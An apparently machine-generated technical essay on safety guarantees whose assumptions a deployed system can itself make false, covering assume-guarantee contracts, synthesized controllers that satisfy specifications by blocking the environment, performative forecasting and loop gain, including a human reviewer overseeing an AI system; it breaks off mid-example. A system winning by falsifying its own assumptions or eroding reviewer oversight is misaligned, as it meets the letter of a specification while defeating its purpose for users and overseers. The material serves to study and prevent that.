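# Safety assumptions that a deployed system changes by its own behavior

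## What a safety guarantee assumes, and how the system can change it

A safety guarantee is a statement that a system will prevent or avoid a particular harm as long as certain conditions hold. For example, a lift will not fall if its load stays under the posted limit. The *environment* of a system is everything outside it that the guarantee depends on, and an *assumption* is a statement about that environment that must be true for the guarantee to apply. A lift's environment is mostly physical. Other systems depend on users, bystanders and institutions such as hospitals or police forces, and these adjust to the system once it is in use. Deploying such a system can therefore break the assumptions under which its designers showed it to be safe.

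Software engineers, control theorists, statisticians and road-safety researchers have all met this problem, usually under different names. They share the practical question of whether a designer can write assumptions that stay true while the system influences the people and institutions those assumptions describe.

### Assumptions, guarantees and contracts

A shop's monitored burglar alarm, for example, signals a monitoring centre when a sensor trips, and staff there call the police. The shop's owner wants the police to come to every break-in. The alarm's maker can ensure that the alarm signals at every break-in, but has to assume that the police come whenever it signals. If both conditions hold, the police come to every break-in.

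Computer scientists call such an arrangement an *assume-guarantee contract* and write it as a pair (A, G), where A is the assumption and G is the guarantee. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) defines both as sets of behaviors, which one can picture as complete histories of what might happen at the shop. A is the set of histories in which the police answer every signal, and G is the set in which they come to every break-in. An environment fits the contract if all its behaviors are in A. A component is an *implementation* of the contract if, together with any environment that fits, it produces only behaviors in G.

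Safety engineers use the same structure when they argue that a product is fit for use. In *Runtime Certification*, Rushby (2008) proposed writing these arguments as theorems of the form A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R, which means that the requirement R can be proved from the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ and the design S. The assumptions can be about people. *The Role of Environmental Deviations in Engineering Robust Systems* (Kang, 2021) gives the example of an infusion pump, which delivers medicine safely only if its operator enters the correct prescription. Rushby expected violated assumptions to be the main source of failure in certified software, because certification already does a good job of making the code match its requirements.

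### Why the proof survives when the assumption fails

The alarm maker can prove a statement of the form "A implies G". In logic, such a statement is false only when A is true and G is false.

| Police answer every signal (A) | Police come to every break-in (G) | "A implies G" |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

Where A is false, logicians call the implication *vacuously* true. The third row might describe a shop where a passer-by happened to phone the police. The maker's theorem is still correct in the fourth row, where burglars empty the shop while the alarm rings and nobody comes.

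The convention sensibly divides responsibility. If the police are on strike, the alarm maker has not sold a faulty alarm. Contract theory builds this division into the guarantee. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) states that every contract is equivalent to its *saturated form*, in which G becomes G ∪ (B \ A), where B is the set of all possible behaviors. Any history that violates the assumption therefore counts as acceptable, including the one with the emptied shop. The same paper defines one contract as at least as strong as another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. A designer can therefore make a contract easier to meet by assuming more. At the extreme, if no history satisfies A, every component implements the contract, including an alarm with no battery.

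A safety proof can accidentally pass a faulty controller because of what it assumes about the environment. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) studies proofs for a controller that must stop a self-driving car in front of obstacles. In the logic it uses, the model of the environment picks an arbitrary action and then tests whether that action satisfies the assumptions. If the test fails, the run aborts and the theorem no longer covers it, so a violated assumption never appears as a crash. If the assumptions are so tight that the car can only brake, a faulty controller passes, and if they rule out every run, the safety requirement is vacuously true. The paper also describes a controller that never brakes and still passes, because the obstacles in the model always move out of the way. It proves conditions on the assumptions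 that prevent both errors.

A careful engineer can find those modeling errors before any car drives. But an assumption can also be true when the proof is written and become false a year later. Running the proof again will not reveal the problem, because nothing in the proof has changed.

### Never true, overtaken by events, or undone by deployment

Some assumptions were never true. Lehman and Ramil (2003), in *Software Evolution*, cite the London Ambulance Service's computer-aided dispatch system, which failed in 1992. Its requirements rested on the unstated assumption that ambulance drivers could operate a complex interface while driving. Watching a few drivers try would have shown that they could not.

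The truth of an *exogenous* assumption depends only on things the system does not affect. Rushby describes a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, in August 2005, whose unit for measuring air data and motion restarted while two of its accelerometers were faulty. The restart algorithm assumed at most one faulty accelerometer, and it had not caused the faults that made this assumption false. The autopilot then responded to essentially random inputs, and the aircraft made a series of wild excursions. Engineers manage such risks with margins, spare parts and monitoring, although Rushby doubts that anyone could have monitored this assumption directly.

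An *endogenous* assumption is one whose truth depends on what the deployed system does. It can be true at design time and become false because of the deployment. One example is the assumption that police will respond to a burglar alarm. British police forces follow a national policy on alarms, which Devon & Cornwall Police (2024) quoted in reply to a freedom-of-information request. After three false calls from an intruder alarm in a rolling 12-month period, police stop responding to it, and the monitoring centre must stop passing on its activations. The withdrawal lasts at least 90 days, according to Matthew Holliday, a director at the National Security Inspectorate, which certifies alarm companies. During that time the site depends on its keyholders.

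The contract (A, G) allows false alarms. A sensor that trips at every burglar and every passing cat fully satisfies it, because it signals at every break-in. But that sensor will soon reach three false calls, so a maker who raises the sensitivity to be sure of meeting the guarantee makes the assumption less likely to keep holding.

Deploying a system can make an assumption false only if the assumption is endogenous. An assumption that was false from the start can't become false, and an exogenous one holds or fails regardless of whether anyone switches the system on. The difference also matters for testing. A maker who measured police response in the week before installation would get an accurate figure, but it would be a poor guide to the response after the third false call.

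In real cases, the system's own behavior is often only one of the causes. In 2023 Seattle's 911 center received about 13,000 burglary calls from alarm companies, according to the Seattle Police Department's *Monitored Alarms*, and fewer than 4% of them involved a confirmed crime that led to an arrest or a report. Since October 2024 the police there have sent officers to such calls only when supporting evidence exists, such as audio, video or an eyewitness. The City of Seattle's *Alarm System Monitoring* cites both the low odds of a crime and "depleted resources" as reasons. So the policy changed partly because few alarms involved a confirmed crime and partly because of a shortage of officers, which had other causes.

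The British policy penalizes the site that made the false calls, but Seattle's rule also took the response away from owners whose alarms had never misfired, because of everybody else's alarms. For those owners the change was exogenous, while for the alarm industry as a whole it was largely endogenous. Whether an assumption counts as endogenous therefore depends on whether the system is defined as a single unit or as every copy in use. For a product that sells in large numbers, the second definition is usually better, since one design decision affects the environment through all the copies together.

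Writers on assumptions have tended to look outside the system for the causes of a broken assumption. Kang's examples of why an environment might deviate from its expected behavior are faulty components, attackers, distracted operators and changes in the world over time. They don't include the system's own effect on its environment.

### Three routes from the system to its environment

That effect can occur in three ways. One is *risk compensation*, in which people take more risk, or less care, because they feel better protected. For example, a cyclist who starts wearing a helmet may ride faster downhill.

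A prediction can also change the outcomes or the population it is about, which is called *performative prediction*. For example, if a navigation app forecasts that a side street will be empty, so many drivers may take it that it fills up.

Users and institutions also change how they work in response to the system. For example, a hospital might buy software that checks prescriptions and then stop paying a pharmacist to check them as well. The police forces that stopped answering alarms are another example.

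Not every deployed system ruins its own assumptions. The reaction to it may be too weak to matter, or may matter only at scale, as on London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed under a crowd but not under a few walkers. The reaction may even help, since some alarm owners presumably fix their sensors after the second false call. NSI guidance describes a Scottish version of the policy that gives owners more warning. Four false calls in twelve months downgrade the response, and three more end it. An owner whose response has only been downgraded can regain full priority by fixing the fault and going three months without a false alarm.

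### Lehman's programs that join the world they model

Meir Lehman, who began studying IBM's programming process in the late 1960s, gave an early account of the problem in his 1980 paper *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution*. Adrian Colyer quotes it at length in a 2020 commentary with the same title. To explain why programmers never finish, Lehman first sorted programs by how they relate to the world.

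An S-program, such as a routine that sorts a list of numbers, has a complete formal specification and is correct if it meets that specification. A P-program solves a real-world problem that its specification can only approximate, so users judge it by how well the solution works, and it needs revision as the world changes. E-programs, such as air traffic control and payroll systems, "mechanize a human or societal activity", and the world changes partly because they are running in it. Lehman wrote, "The program has become a part of the world it models," and concluded that an adequate model would have to contain the program and the effects of running it.

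Lehman held that a proof of correctness for an E-program may be "formally correct but useless". A program that violates its specification may still serve its users well. He still saw a use for proofs, because he thought programmers could always keep dividing an E-program until every module was an S-program, which could be proved correct against its own specification. In contract terms, the modules make assumptions about one another, and engineers can check those. The assumptions about people remain where the system meets its users.

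More than twenty years later, Lehman and Ramil restated the point that developing, installing and using a system changes both the activity it serves and the domain it works in. They also argued that because a program is finite and the real world has an unlimited number of attributes, every program leaves some out, and each omission amounts to an assumption that the attribute does not matter. Nobody can list all these assumptions, let alone know which are false. Lehman and Ramil therefore advised developers to record the ones they could identify and to review them periodically and whenever the domain changes.

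They also reported that in every failed system they had recently examined, the underlying cause was an assumption that was unjustified from the start or that changes outside the software had made invalid. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if a program rests on an unlimited number of assumptions, almost any failure can be described as one of them being false. It is odd that their list of causes does not separately include changes that the software itself brings about, given what they say about installation and use.

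Lehman understood that a program and the world it runs in change each other, but he offered no way to measure how strong this effect is or to predict which assumptions will survive it. His remedy was maintenance, in which developers notice that the program no longer fits the world and revise the program. This is tolerable for payroll software but a poor plan when the first sign of a mismatch is an injury.

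### A human reviewer as an assumption

Suppose that an AI system processes cases of some kind, say insurance claims, and gets 1% of them wrong. A human reviewer checks every output and catches 90% of the errors. The share of all cases that go out wrong is then

0.01 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.001,

or 0.1%. In 100,000 cases the system makes 1,000 errors, the reviewer catches 900, and 100 get through.

As a contract, the assumption A is that the system has a 1% error rate and the reviewer catches at least 90% of its errors. The guarantee G, which follows arithmetically from A, is that at most 0.1% of cases go out wrong. The number of wrong cases that reach the customer depends on the share of errors the reviewer misses. If the catch rate drops from 90% to 80%, that share doubles from 10% to 20%, and 200 wrong cases in 100,000 go out instead of 100. The AI system would be no worse than before, and A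 would still imply G.

The company would presumably get its 90% by giving reviewers a batch of outputs with known errors and counting how many they found. Its calculation would then treat the figure as a fixed property of the reviewer, much as an engineer treats the breaking strength of a cable. But the guarantee may not hold if the 90% depends on the system.

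## Proofs that hold because the system breaks its own assumption

If passing cats keep setting off an alarm and police stop responding to it, the alarm has broken its safety assumption by accident. Other systems satisfy their specifications by breaking an assumption. If a controller only has to make "A implies G" true, where A is the assumption and G is the guarantee, and its behavior affects A, it can succeed by making A false. The specification then holds whether or not G does. Computer scientists encountered this problem when they began to generate controllers automatically, and they responded by defining exactly when an assumption is one the system cannot make false.

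### Building a controller by solving a game

*Reactive synthesis* automatically constructs a controller from a specification. An engineer specifies what the controller must achieve and what it may assume about its environment. A program either produces a controller that meets the specification or reports that none exists.

The program treats the task as a game between two players who take turns forever. The environment chooses inputs, such as whether someone presses a button, and the system responds by choosing outputs. A *strategy* is a rule that determines the system's response to every possible history. It wins if "A implies G" holds whatever inputs the environment chooses. A specification is *realizable* if a winning strategy exists.

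Engineers often write such specifications in linear temporal logic, which adds words like "always", "next" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Synthesis from the full logic can take time that is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, as Maoz and Ringert note in *GR(1) Synthesis for LTL Specification Patterns*. Many tools therefore accept only a restricted class of specifications called GR(1) (Generalized Reactivity of rank 1), because the time needed to solve a GR(1) game grows only with the square of the number of states. In this class, the assumption and the guarantee each have three parts: initial conditions, *safety* conditions that must hold at every step, and *liveness* conditions that must come true again and again without end.

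Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, give the example of an emergency-braking system. Its controller assumes that the car starts 20 to 30 meters from the obstacle, that the warning signals always match the distance, and that the road becomes clear again and again. In return it guarantees that the car starts in its moving mode, that it commands a stop whenever the obstacle is within 10 meters, and that it returns to the moving mode again and again. With one liveness condition on each side, the general form is

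(start_A ∧ □ step_A ∧ □◇ live_A) ⇒ (start_G ∧ □ step_G ∧ □◇ live_G),

where □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", and □◇ therefore means "again and again". The left side is the A of an assume-guarantee contract and the right side is the G.

### A system that never grants a request

Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, describe a system that receives requests and issues grants. One can picture programs asking for a shared printer. The guarantee is that every request gets a grant at the next step. The assumption has two parts: requests keep coming forever, and after a request nobody makes another until a grant has arrived. With r for a request, g for a grant, ○ for "at the next step" and W for "unless", the specification is

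(□◇r ∧ □(r → ○(¬r W g))) → □(r → ○g).

The obvious controller, which grants each request as it comes, satisfies the formula, but so does one that never grants anything. Suppose a request arrives and the controller ignores it. The environment must now wait for a grant before sending another request, but no grant ever comes. If the environment sends no more requests, it breaks the first part of the assumption, that requests keep coming, and if it sends another, it breaks the second part. The assumption is false either way, so the implication is vacuously true and the useless controller is formally correct.

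Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises the team's owners a win as long as no player gets injured during the match. The coach can keep the promise by working hard, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

GR(1) tools block this trick by using a stricter form of the implication, in which the system must keep its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. A system that ignores a request loses because it breaks "a grant at the next step" before the environment has done anything wrong. But Bloem and colleagues show that the problem returns if the guarantee only requires that every request eventually gets a grant. A controller that never grants then wins again, because the grant might always come later and there is no moment at which the system has definitely broken the guarantee.

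### A robot that blocks the other robot forever

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example with two robots in a maze of six cells. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so the robots can move between the rows only through the middle column.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | goal of robot 1 | passage | goal of robot 2 |
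| Lower row | goal and start of robot 2 | passage | goal and start of robot 1 |

Robot 1 is the system and must visit both its corners again and again. Robot 2 is the environment. At each turn, robot 2 moves first, by at most one cell, and robot 1 sees the move before making its own. Neither can enter an occupied cell. If robot 2 had no other constraints, it could stay in the passage and robot 1 would never get through. The specification therefore assumes that robot 2 also visits both its corners again and again, which means it must eventually clear the passage.

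In one sensible strategy, robot 1 waits in its lower corner until robot 2 has moved to the upper row, then steps into the lower middle cell. Once robot 2 reaches the upper right corner, robot 1 moves up and then left to its own goal. The two then swap back in the same way and repeat the cycle forever.

Majumdar and colleagues gave the problem to a synthesis tool called slugs, which returned a different strategy. Robot 1 again waits for robot 2 to reach the upper row. It then drives to the lower left corner, which is one of robot 2's goals, and stays there forever. If robot 2 doesn't set off immediately, robot 1 parks in the passage instead. In both cases robot 2 can no longer visit both its corners. This makes the assumption false, so robot 1 satisfies the specification without ever reaching the upper left corner.

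The tool is working as designed, since it searches for any strategy that makes the formula true, including one that makes the assumption false. Majumdar and colleagues report that synthesis tools regularly produce such strategies. Given the burglar-alarm contract and a model of the British police policy, a tool might design an alarm that rings four times in its first week. The first three would be false calls that end the police response, and nobody would answer the fourth. The assumption that police answer every signal would then be false, so the alarm could stay silent through every later burglary without violating the contract.

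### Testing the specification with an impossible goal

One remedy is to check the specification before building a system from it. Following work by Klein and Pnueli, researchers call a specification *well-separated* if the system cannot force the environment to violate the specification's assumptions. In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) present software that detects specifications without this property and finds a minimal set of assumptions responsible. They ran it on 79 specifications and found the defect to be common.

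The test keeps the assumptions, removes every restriction on the system, and gives the system the impossible goal of making a false statement come true again and again. The system can then win only by making the assumptions fail. If it has a winning strategy from any state that the environment can reach, the specification is not well-separated. Both examples above fail the test because, whatever its goal, the system can break the assumptions by never granting in one and by parking in the passage in the other.

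Because the test removes the system's restrictions, it can also flag a specification for something no real controller could do. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, found this in a simulated delivery task, where one assumption was that the robot never carries two items at once. The robot's own rules forbade it to pick up a second item, but the test had dropped those rules, so it found a violation. When Conner and colleagues reworded the assumption to constrain the next state instead of the current one, the finding disappeared in all seven specifications they tried, and the synthesized strategies did not change.

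### Keeping the environment's options open

The maze has a perfectly good solution, so it would be a pity to reject its specification. Majumdar and colleagues instead restrict the strategy. They call a strategy *non-conflicting* if, after every finite history it allows, the environment can still continue in a way that meets its liveness assumptions. Formally, a strategy f must satisfy

pfx(L(f)) = pfx(L(f) ∩ L(A)),

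where L(f) is the set of infinite runs that f allows, L(A) is the set of runs that satisfy the assumptions, and pfx gives all the finite beginnings of the runs in a set. Every beginning that can occur under f must also be the beginning of some run under f in which the assumptions hold. Parking in the lower left corner violates this, because no continuation lets robot 2 visit that corner again.

The specification cannot include this requirement as another guarantee, because a GR(1) formula is true or false of a single run, while non-conflictingness depends on the other runs that could have branched off from it. Suppose a recording shows robot 2 moving back and forth forever without reaching its corner. The recording would be the same whether the way was open and robot 2 never took it, or robot 1 would have blocked any attempt. Records of real deployments have the same limitation. A log of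 police responses shows what officers did after each signal, but not what they could still have done after a different one.

Majumdar and colleagues therefore changed the algorithm. The usual one uses three nested loops to recalculate sets of states until they stop changing. Theirs uses four, but its running time still grows with the square of the number of states. The resulting controller ensures that both A and G hold, provided the environment meets its assumptions whenever the system doesn't prevent it from doing so. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024), in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, likewise synthesize "kind controllers", which never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption, even where the specification would allow it.

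### Assumptions that the environment can always satisfy

A designer can also leave the controller unrestricted and choose a better assumption. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) studies how to repair a specification that is unrealizable because it assumes too little. In one example, every request must eventually get a grant, but the system may not issue a grant in the step after a "cancel" signal. No controller can meet this specification if the environment cancels at every step. Assuming that nobody ever cancels would solve the problem, but a controller built on that assumption could ignore the cancel signal. It is enough to make the milder assumption that each request is eventually followed by a step without a cancellation.

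Chatterjee and colleagues wanted the assumption to be as weak as possible and to constrain only the environment. By the second requirement, they meant that the environment must be able to satisfy the assumption whatever the system does. The first requirement was harder to meet because sometimes no single weakest assumption exists, and finding the smallest sufficient set of liveness conditions is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

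Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, gave up on the smallest set and asked for three other properties:

- An assumption is *sufficient* if it lets the system win from every position where the two players could reach the system's goal by cooperating.
- It is *implementable* if the environment has a strategy that satisfies it from every position, whatever the system does.
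- It is *permissive* if every run that achieves the system's goal also satisfies the assumption, so that it rules out no successful form of cooperation.

Sufficiency alone does not make an assumption useful. Anand and colleagues describe a game with the assumption that play passes along a certain edge of the graph again and again, but only the system can choose that edge. The system can falsify the assumption by never choosing the edge, so every strategy counts as winning and the assumption is trivially sufficient. Similarly, an alarm could falsify the assumption that the police answer at least one of its signals a month by never sending any. Implementability rules out such assumptions.

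Parity games are a standard form to which other games of this kind can be reduced. For a parity game with n positions, the algorithm finds an assumption with all three properties in O(n⁴) time. It builds assumptions from three templates: the environment never makes a certain move, the environment makes a certain move only finitely often, or, if the environment keeps getting the chance to make a move from a certain group, it keeps making moves from that group.

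Implementability is stricter than non-conflictingness. The maze assumption is not implementable, since robot 1 can stop robot 2 from reaching its corners. To make it implementable, a designer would have to weaken it, perhaps by requiring robot 2 to reach its corners only if robot 1 stays out of the way for long enough. Bloem and colleagues discuss an earlier guideline of this kind, which requires that the environment be able to satisfy its assumptions whatever the system does. They call this condition "rather strong", but it means the designer need not trust the controller, because no controller can make such an assumption impossible to satisfy.

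### What happened with synthesized robot supervisors

Conner and colleagues tested how much of this matters in practice. They synthesized supervisors, programs that choose a robot's next action, such as moving, grasping or putting something down. Each action returns success or failure. The four tasks involved a coffee maker, a river-crossing puzzle, the simulated delivery and a quadcopter flight. The coffee and delivery tasks each had two versions, making six comparisons.

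If the environment is allowed to make an action fail every time, no supervisor can guarantee that the task will be finished. Conner and colleagues compared two ways to avoid this problem.

*Fair-Outcome* adds an assumption meant to express that repeated attempts eventually succeed. As written, it requires only that, again and again, either the robot is not attempting the action or the attempt succeeds. In the puzzle and the delivery task, the supervisor has to log each failure before retrying. It isn't attempting the action while it logs, so each logging step satisfies the assumption. The environment can therefore make every attempt fail without violating the assumption, which makes the specification unrealizable.

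The natural repair is a *pending* flag, which switches on when an attempt starts and stays on until one succeeds. The new assumption is that, infinitely often, either the flag is off or an attempt succeeds. This made the specifications realizable, but partly because the supervisor can avoid finishing the task by making the assumption false. If it stops trying after a failure, the flag stays on forever and no attempt can succeed.

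*System-Goal* makes no liveness assumptions about the environment and weakens the guarantee instead. The supervisor must repeatedly either reach the goal or observe a failed attempt.

| Task | Fair-Outcome | Fair-Outcome with pending flag | System-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee maker with failures | usable | usable | usable |
| River crossing | unrealizable | usable | usable |
| Delivery without doors | unrealizable | trapped | usable |
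| Delivery with doors | unrealizable | trapped | usable |
| Quadcopter | usable | trapped | usable |

The table leaves out the simpler coffee maker, in which nothing fails and the formulations coincide. "Trapped" means that the finished supervisor could enter states from which it could never reach its goal. Conner and colleagues wrote an auditing program that searches each synthesized strategy for such traps. In the delivery task without doors, it found them in all 44 trials of Fair-Outcome with the pending flag, which covered two action encodings and 22 variable orderings. In one of these traps, the robot keeps repeating the put-down action and never tries to move again.

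System-Goal without the flag was the only formulation that produced working controllers under both encodings in all six comparisons within the time limit. For the delivery task with doors, the two Fair-Outcome entries come from only one encoding, because the other didn't finish in time.

Memory use and solving time gave little warning of traps. In the delivery task without doors, the trapped specifications had peak memory use within 6% of that of the good ones and took 1.4 to 2 times as long to solve. The well-separation test flagged every specification that led to a trap, but it also flagged several that still gave usable controllers. Conner and colleagues also tried adding a guarantee that the supervisor keeps retrying whatever is pending. This changed nothing, because a supervisor that has broken the assumption no longer has to meet the new guarantee either.

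Fair-Outcome with the flag contains a variable that the supervisor controls, even though it looks like a statement about the environment. A designer can look for such variables by eye, and the well-separation test finds many of those the designer misses. System-Goal avoids the problem but gives a weaker guarantee. If attempts keep failing forever, even with successes in between, the supervisor can satisfy the guarantee without ever finishing, though this weakness is at least visible in the guarantee itself. A clean audit establishes that a path to the goal always remains open, but not that the robot will take it.

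### Whether this carries over to people

Synthesis has an advantage when the environment includes people, because nobody has to predict what they will do. A winning strategy works against every behavior the assumption allows, so the designer only has to be right about the assumption.

The remedies ensure only that the environment *can* satisfy the assumption. Majumdar and colleagues assume that it will, unless the system prevents it. That is reasonable for robot 2 if somebody has programmed it to visit its corners. It is much less reasonable for the police, because a policy keeps officers away after the third false call even though the alarm does nothing to stop them from driving to the shop. Bloem and colleagues advise scepticism about assumptions on any component whose work a human operator carries out, and that scepticism is warranted here even if the system does not restrict what the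 operator can do.

Whether an assumption is implementable also depends on how the designer models people's moves. If the police in the model can either respond or not respond after every signal, the assumption that they answer every signal is implementable, because they could always choose to respond. If the model instead includes the policy as a fixed rule, so that the third false call removes the option of responding, the same assumption is no longer implementable. Anand and colleagues' definitions give the right answer for each model, but they don't determine which model the designer should use.

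These proofs also need a finite graph that contains every possible move. That graph is easy to draw for two robots and six cells, but for an institution, the important move may be one that nobody has thought of. For example, a model that let police only respond or not respond to each call would have left out Seattle's requirement for supporting evidence before officers are sent to an alarm.

A designer can pass the test by leaving the system out of the assumption. In *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis*, Brenguier (2018) calls an assumption *ensurable* if no controller can falsify it, which is close to implementability. He proves that any assumption that mentions only the system's inputs is ensurable, provided it can be true. He notes that such assumptions suit environments whose behavior does not depend on the system's outputs. "The reviewer reads every case attentively" mentions only what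 the reviewer does, so it is ensurable by this result, but a real reviewer's attention may still depend on what the system displays.

The tests are more useful for rejecting assumptions than for approving them. The assumption that the reviewer will catch 90% of an AI system's errors is not implementable if the system may send any number of cases a day, because at some volume nobody could read them all. More training or goodwill can't fix this, so the designer has to cap the number of cases. With the cap, the reviewer can do the job. If the reviewer then starts to skim after seeing a thousand correct outputs in a row, the assumption would still pass every test in this section, because the reviewer could still read carefully.

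When a system leaves people able to break an assumption, what it does afterwards matters. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system that assumes fewer than 100 planes will arrive at once. If 100 arrive, a controller that only satisfies its formal specification may stop serving planes altogether. A better one would respond a little more slowly or turn away the extra plane. They therefore want a small violation of the assumption to cause only a small violation of the guarantee, which requires a way to measure the size of each violation.

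The liveness conditions of GR(1) don't provide such a measure, because they require an event to happen again and again without specifying how often. A reviewer who caught one error a year, forever, would satisfy the assumption. The insurance company needs the reviewer to catch 90% of errors, and needs to know how much that figure will change when the system changes.

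## Assumptions written as limits on how strongly the environment responds

The assumption "the reviewer catches 90% of errors" can become false when the system sends the reviewer more cases. The insurance company could instead assume that the catch rate falls by at most two percentage points for every extra 100 cases a day. This is a *response bound*, a limit on how much the environment changes for a given change in the system. If the company sends 300 more cases a day and the catch rate drops from 90% to 84%, the original assumption is false but the response bound still holds.

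A response bound can also be wrong, because people may react more strongly than the designer expected. But the bound already includes the system's behavior as a variable, so a change in that behavior alone no longer makes it false. The designer has to find out how strong the reaction is and how weak it must be for the guarantee to hold.

### Public forecasts that still come true

In the 1950s, economists studied a very mild assumption about how people react to forecasts. Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would change the activity it described. Two papers offered a formal reply in 1954, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Herbert Simon studied election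 forecasts, which can draw voters toward the leader or the underdog.

Both papers are about whether a forecaster can publish a forecast and still be right. Let R be the function that maps a published forecast ŷ to the outcome it leads to. The forecast comes true if ŷ = R(ŷ), which makes it a *fixed point* of R.

Suppose a candidate would get 62% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. For each point a published forecast is above 50%, the candidate's share falls by half a point, because some supporters stay at home. For each point it is below 50%, the share rises by half a point. If a forecaster publishes 62%, the share falls six points to 56%, and the forecast is wrong. A forecast of 58% is correct, because it lowers the share by four points to 58%.

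The 1954 papers proved that a correct forecast exists whenever the outcome is bounded and R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. For a single number, the proof can be drawn in a square with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis. The forecast equals the outcome along the diagonal from the lower left to the upper right. The curve R starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. Because R is continuous, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to several outcomes at once.

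Without continuity, the curve can jump over the diagonal. If supporters become complacent whenever the forecast is 50% or more, the candidate might get 40% of the vote after such a forecast and 60% after any lower one, so every forecast would be wrong.

Critics have doubted that social reactions are continuous. In a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the cosmologist John Barrow objected that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete choices such as votes. He is right, but in a large electorate a continuous curve may approximate the vote share closely, and the forecast at that curve's fixed point is then off by no more than the approximation error. The problem is bigger if many people switch at once. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites a 1995 argument by Henshel that the 1954 result rarely applies, because continuous reactions are inconsistent with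 how societies work. The British alarm policy supports Henshel's view, since the police response stops after the third false call instead of fading gradually.

Even when R has a jump, a forecaster can match outcomes on average by randomizing, though the forecasts may not be useful. With the complacent supporters, the forecaster could toss a coin and publish either 49% or 51%. Forecasts and outcomes would both average 50%, but every forecast would miss by 11 points. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that random forecasts can always match outcomes on average, and in several stricter senses, even if R is discontinuous, but also shows that they may explain none of the variation in outcomes.

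Even if R is continuous, the forecaster has to find the fixed point. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this requires knowing R, including how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

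A forecaster who doesn't know R might use trial and error, each week publishing the vote share that the last forecast produced. In the original example, the forecasts would be 62%, 56%, 59%, 57.5% and 58.25%, and the error would halve each time. Now suppose that each additional point in the forecast lowers the vote share by one and a half points instead of half a point. R is still continuous and a correct forecast still exists, at 54.8%, but the same procedure gives 62%, 44%, 71% and 30.5%, moving further from it each time. Continuity guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but whether this procedure approaches it depends on the size of the reaction.

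### Loop gain

Engineers measure such a reaction by its *loop gain*, the factor that multiplies a disturbance in one trip from the system to the environment and back. For example, a microphone may be connected to an amplifier and a loudspeaker in the same room. If the amplifier makes the sound 10 times as strong and 5% of the loudspeaker's output returns to the microphone, the loop gain g is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5.

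If a sound of size 1 enters the microphone and continues, the first trip adds g, the second adds g², and so on. The total is

x = 1 + g + g² + g³ + …

Everything after the first term is g times the whole sum, so x = 1 + gx. Solving for x gives

x = 1/(1 − g).

| Loop gain | Total after 1 trip | Total after 5 trips | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.97 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 4.69 | 10 |
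| 1 | 2 | 6 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 7.72 | no limit |

At a gain of 1, every trip adds as much as the one before, and the loudspeaker's howl grows until the equipment can't get any louder. The formula applies only if the sum settles, which requires g to be between −1 and 1. When the gain is negative, the environment's response opposes the disturbance. At −0.5, a disturbance of size 1 shrinks to about 0.67. The second election example had a gain of −1.5, so the forecasts swung further each week.

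The formula also shows why a gain just below 1 is a poor design. If an engineer estimates the gain at 0.5 and it is really 0.55, the disturbance settles at 2.2 instead of 2. If the estimate is 0.9 and the true gain is 0.95, the disturbance settles at 20 instead of 10.

The loop gain is the amplification multiplied by the fraction of sound the room returns, and the engineer controls only the amplification. If the room returns at most 5% of the sound, any amplification below 20 keeps the loop gain below 1. The 5% limit holds at any volume, whereas an assumption that the room is quiet would become false as soon as the loudspeaker came on. Statisticians use a similar bound for predictive models, called the sensitivity of the distribution map, which limits how far the data distribution can move for a given change in the model.

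### Two contracts that rely on each other

In larger designs, different teams write contracts for different components, and each contract includes assumptions about the other components. Suppose two neighboring shops have alarms with sound sensors, so that each siren sometimes sets off the alarm next door. The maker of alarm A guarantees that it will sound at most 10 times a day if alarm B does the same, and the maker of B gives the matching guarantee. Because each guarantee depends on the other, the two together don't ensure that either alarm stays within the limit. If both sound 50 times in a day, both assumptions are false and neither maker has broken a contract. Saoud, Girard and Fribourg (2021), in *Assume-guarantee contracts for continuous-time systems*, call this circularity arguably the main difficulty in contract-based design.

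Kim, Arcak and Seshia (2017), in *A Small Gain Theorem for Parametric Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, addressed it with contracts that contain a variable. A *parametric contract* is a family of guarantees, one for each value of a parameter p. For the alarms, it might look like this:

- If B sounds at most p times a day, A sounds at most 1 + 0.5p times.
- If A sounds at most p times a day, B sounds at most 1 + 0.8p times.

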